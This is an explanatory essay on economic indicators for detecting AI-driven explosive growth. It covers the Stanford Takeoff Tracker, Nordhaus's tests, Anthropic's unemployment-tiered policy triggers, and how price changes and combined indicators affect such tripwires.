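Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The two long waits in the table come from extending past trends, which is a weak way to predict when an acceleration will happen. Suppose σ is 1.25, capital starts with 40% of income, and the effective quantity of capital grows 10% a year faster than that of labour. Capital's income then grows 2% a year faster than labour's. Its share rises by about half a percentage point a year, as it did after 2000, and takes 90 years to reach 80%. If the gap in growth rates widened to 100% a year, the share would take only nine years to reach 80%, and nobody could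 predict that change from earlier data.

One commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, accepted the results as evidence against an early singularity. From economic arguments like these alone, the commenter would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but would still see a meaningful chance of one soon. The commenter also thought that Nordhaus relied on fairly little short-term data and on strong assumptions about what technological change would look like.

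### Stanford's twelve indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched its Takeoff Tracker in June to continue this work with monthly updates. "Takeoff" here means explosive growth driven by AI. The tracker still uses Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share of income, and information capital's share of all capital.

It drops the other three. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab explains that timely and consistent estimates of σ are hard to maintain and interpret. Productivity growth missing from the official accounts is, by definition, hard to find in regular statistics. The lab hopes to add a measure of it from its GDP-B project.

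The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could rise or fall. The ratio rises while companies build data centres that do not yet produce much. But in an economy where each robot can build A robots a year, the ratio is 1 ÷ A. If engineers raise A from 0.5 to 2, the ratio falls from 2 to 0.5, even though growth speeds up.

The lab added output growth, labour productivity, real interest rates, energy use and the network-adjusted private capital share. This last measure is the share of spending on a product that goes to the owners of capital, counting every stage of the supply chain. Suppose a factory sells a machine for $100, of which $30 goes to wages, $30 to the factory's owners and $40 to parts makers. If the parts makers' revenue is split equally between their workers and owners, capital receives $50 in total, or 50%. A share of 100% would mean that machines were made without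 paid labour at any stage, so the measure is close to a direct test for robots that build robots.

| Evidence of takeoff, mid-2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP and labour productivity; real interest rates; total energy use; network-adjusted capital share in electronics, and the highest in any industry |
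| Contradictory | None |

All three growth measures were neutral, and the network-adjusted share in electronics was flat or falling slightly. Both strong readings came from shares that had been rising since long before generative AI.

Old trends count because the lab compares each indicator with its trend value in 2010. The lab fits a linear trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019 and estimates how much the indicator normally fluctuates around that trend. It then simulates the years after 2019 as if the indicator had fluctuated around the 2010 value, and compares the results with the actual one-year average. An average at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence. An average at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence.

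An indicator can therefore reach the strong category by continuing an old trend. If a share rose by 0.3 percentage points every year, it would be 4.8 points above its 2010 value by 2026. If 95% of the simulations stayed within 3 points of the 2010 value, the lab would class the rise as strong evidence even if AI had no effect on it. The lab chose this method because it regards a persistent trend as evidence. It also warns that the indicators are consistent with a takeoff but do not prove that one is coming.

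Some indicators would cross the thresholds by chance. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the 12 indicators were independent, an average of 2.4 would be at or above the 80th percentile, and there would be a 46% chance of at least one strong reading. Five indicators actually reached the 80th percentile, two of them with strong readings. That is more than chance alone would usually produce, but the old trends could account for the difference.

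### Policies that wait for a trigger

No policies are attached to the Takeoff Tracker. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, has proposed US policies that depend mainly on the unemployment rate.

| Tier | Unemployment | Proposed responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with rapid turnover between jobs | Investment accounts for all working-age adults, insurance against lower pay in a new job, training grants |
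| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, support for people who have used them up, rules to manage the pace of displacement |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support for much of the workforce, possibly with a basic income, public wealth funds and new taxes |

Anthropic chose unemployment because it is published regularly, widely understood and directly reflects the health of the labour market. It also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, labour's share of income and how many people are in the labour force. It lists candidate policies for the third tier but does not yet advocate any of them.

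The third threshold is vague, so a law using it would have to specify which unemployment peak applies. The official monthly rate, which goes back to 1948, peaked at just under 15% in April 2020, while estimates for 1933 are around 25%.

The United States already has an economic tripwire of this kind. The Extended Benefits programme, which Congress created in 1970, lengthens unemployment insurance in states where unemployment is high. Anthropic notes that the programme's triggers can go off late and unevenly, and that Congress has also repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests making the extension automatic and uniform across states. The programme's record shows that a trigger can work poorly even when it uses a familiar monthly statistic.

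Some policies also have to start before any trigger could go off. Money in an investment account that earns 5% a year grows by 165% in 20 years but by only 10% in two. Anthropic puts such accounts in its first tier for this reason.

The unemployment rate does not show why people are out of work. It reached 10% in 2009 because of a financial crisis. This hardly matters for unemployment insurance, since people who lose their jobs in a recession need the money too. But if rules that slow the adoption of AI were tied to the unemployment rate, a similar recession would trigger them even though AI had not caused the job losses.

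Trammell gives the example of a basic income that depends on capital's share of income. Some people want to introduce one now because they expect wages to fall, while others object to paying for it before that happens. They might agree on a law under which payments start to rise only once capital's share passes, say, 80%. Trammell thinks such agreements could be valuable because AI may speed up events more than legislation, leaving too little time to respond afterwards.

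But an 80% capital share does not imply that workers are poorer. If capital's share rises from 40% to 80%, labour's share falls from 60% to 20%, so total wages are unchanged if output has tripled. Output triples in 55 years at 2% annual growth and in six years at 20%. If output does not grow, total wages will have fallen by a third by the time capital's share reaches 60%. A rule meant to protect workers' incomes should therefore also include a measure of wages.

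### How diverging prices affect each measure

| Measure | What it tracks | Needs a deflator? | Effect of diverging prices | How it could miss or misfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | The division of income between owners and workers | No | Can fall when machine-made output becomes cheap | Misses automation limited by human bottlenecks; rises with monopoly profits |
| Information capital at current cost | The weight of computers and software in business assets | Yes, to revalue old assets | Falling prices shrink it | Misses growth in computing power; rises when chips are scarce |
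| Real interest rates | Demand for funds and expected growth in income | Yes | The real return depends on what savers want to buy | Misses changes that investors do not expect; rises with government borrowing |
| Energy use | Physical use of resources | No | None directly | Misses gains in efficiency; rises with extreme weather |
| Unemployment | People who want work and cannot find it | No | None directly | Misses falling pay and people who stop looking; rises in recessions |
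| AI satellite accounts | The size of the AI sector | Only for real output | The choice of deflator can dominate the result | Spending misses cheaper AI; it rises when computing gets dearer |
| Quantities of particular goods | Output of those goods | No, if quality stays constant | None directly | Misses new goods; rises when an unimportant good becomes abundant |

Measuring capital's share of income requires no deflator, but the Baumol effect can still lower that share. Suppose machines make everything in sector A, people make everything in sector H, and buyers initially spend half their money on each. Capital's share of income then equals A's share of spending. If A's output quadruples every year while H's stays the same, capital's share after five years is 0.1% when σ is 0.5 and 97% when σ is 2. A tripwire set at 80% would go off after two years when σ is 2, but never when σ is 0.5. A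 low σ also makes GDP growth fall towards zero, so tracking GDP growth as well would not help much. Near-complete automation could be equally hard to detect, since capital's share of income levels off at about one third in Aghion and colleagues' simulation of it.

Information capital has a similar weakness. If companies tripled their computing capacity in a year and the price per unit fell by two thirds, its value at current cost would not change. Price increases, such as the recent ones for memory chips that Carollo and colleagues report, raise the value without adding computing power. If memory made up a tenth of the value of information equipment and its price rose 50%, the equipment would be worth 5% more.

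Errors in price indexes matter here too, because statisticians have to estimate the current value of most old equipment. They start from what companies paid for it, subtract depreciation and adjust the rest for later price changes. The official index missed the rapid fall in chip prices after 2009, which would have made older computers seem more valuable than they were.

Interest rates might give an earlier warning than output, because they partly reflect expectations. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them a higher return. A rising return on investment in machines would push rates up too. The lab uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds.

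That protection covers the average basket of consumer goods, but a saver may plan to buy something else. Suppose the nominal interest rate is 5%, software prices fall 20% a year and nursing prices rise 6% a year. A saver who plans to buy software earns a real return of 31%, while one who plans to buy nursing care loses about 1%. A single real rate would poorly summarize the return to saving in such an economy.

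A rise in interest rates is also hard to interpret. It could reflect fear instead of expected prosperity, since people who expect AI to cause a fatal catastrophe would have little reason to save. AI investment may raise rates before AI makes anyone more productive, because it competes with other projects for money, electricity and skilled workers. Korinek and McKelvey expect this investment to raise the natural rate of interest, the rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slumps. But central banks infer that rate largely from the national accounts, which identify AI activity poorly, so they may see only a weak, late signal.

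Energy use is a physical quantity, so measuring it requires no price deflator. But it is a loose guide to what machines can do, because their energy efficiency changes so much. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a given amount of computing has fallen roughly ten-trillion-fold since ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that in 2025 AI's electricity bill doubled, the amount of computing tripled and quality-adjusted AI output rose more than 20-fold. A tripwire on energy use would therefore have registered only a small part of the growth in AI output.

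Measuring unemployment doesn't require a deflator either. But in Baumol's model everyone keeps a job, because workers move from the progressive sector to the stagnant one. AI could transform much of the economy in the same way without triggering even Anthropic's second tier. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. If 10 out of 100 workers lose their jobs and all keep looking, unemployment is 10%. If five of them stop looking, it is 5 ÷ 95, or 5.3%.

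AI satellite accounts would give the most direct measure of the AI sector. Korinek and McKelvey suggest starting with spending on computing, the physical amount of computing, and AI output adjusted for quality. They think a finance ministry that relies on conventional statistics could greatly underestimate the chance that revenue from taxes on work will collapse. It also could not tell how much a tax on AI would raise.

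Spending in current dollars is the better measure for a tax, because tax revenue depends on it. It is also more useful for a tripwire. Suppose a government decided to act when AI output reached 10% of GDP. In current dollars, AI output was about 0.8% of GDP in 2025. It would take roughly three more years to reach 10% if it kept growing 145% a year, though that growth rate is unlikely to last. In quality-adjusted 2023 dollars, AI output was already about as large as the whole economy, so the tripwire would have gone off while AI spending was still less than 1% of GDP.

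Such accounts may take a long time to build. Korinek and McKelvey point out that national accounts began counting R&D as investment decades after this was first proposed.

Governments could also count particular goods, such as houses or industrial robots. Riedel recommends measuring things like energy use directly if one cares about them. Counting avoids the problem of weights only because someone has already chosen which goods matter. Trammell imagines someone turning the oceans into orange juice. The count of orange juice would rise enormously, but the world would mostly just gain free orange juice.

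One could instead calculate how many copies of today's whole basket of goods the economy could buy at future prices. Riedel points out that the slowest-growing good in the basket eventually determines this figure too. The figure is a Paasche index, so in the original two-sector example, year 3's spending of $200 would buy 1.43 copies of the year 1 basket, the same figure as growth measured at year 3 prices.

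### Combining indicators

The lab uses several indicators to avoid depending too much on any one. Suppose a government has three, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year and a 60% chance of detecting a real transformation. If their errors are independent, the rule for combining the indicators makes a large difference.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a transformation |
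|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 5% | 60% |
| Any one of three | 14% | 94% |
| At least two of three | 0.7% | 65% |
| All three | 0.01% | 22% |

Requiring two out of three indicators is better in both respects than relying on one. But the errors in economic indicators are seldom independent. A boom in data-centre construction could raise electricity generation, information capital and interest rates together, and a low σ could hold down both GDP growth and capital's share of income. A useful combination would include measures that fail for different reasons, such as wages, the network-adjusted capital share and the amount of computing.

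A combination is also harder to write into law. Legislators would have to agree on which measures to include, the thresholds and what to do when an agency changed one of the data series. The lab can revise its methods and let readers judge the result, but people's benefits or taxes could depend on a legal trigger. Anthropic's approach is a compromise, with one main trigger and a list of other measures for officials to watch.

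Trammell doubts that any general-purpose measure could replace GDP. He would track energy consumption to find out how quickly humanity is using up the universe's available energy. To measure how well off people are, he favours some improved version of a measure that he and Jones built from interest rates and the value of a statistical life, which is based on how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death.

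One can see roughly why those two figures might be enough. The value of a statistical life is the value of being alive divided by the value of an extra dollar. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, and interest rates indicate how quickly. In a standard model of saving,

growth in the value of being alive = growth in the value of a statistical life − (interest rate − rate of impatience)

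where the rate of impatience is how much people discount future well-being simply because it is in the future. If the value of a statistical life rises 8% a year, the interest rate is 5% and the rate of impatience is 2%, the value of being alive grows 5% a year. Both the interest rate and the value of a statistical life can be in current dollars, so the calculation needs no deflator and no list of goods. It could therefore count the benefit of goods that nobody has invented yet. But estimates of the value of a statistical life vary widely and often come from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, so the measure is better suited to studying decades than to triggering a policy within months.

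Trammell's advice to choose a measure for each question also applies to policy. A government that wants to support people who lose their jobs can use unemployment and wages, while one that wants to replace lost payroll taxes can use labour's share of income. If a government averaged these measures with energy use and information capital, a surge in data-centre construction could raise benefits before anyone had lost a job, or a lull could delay them after many people had.
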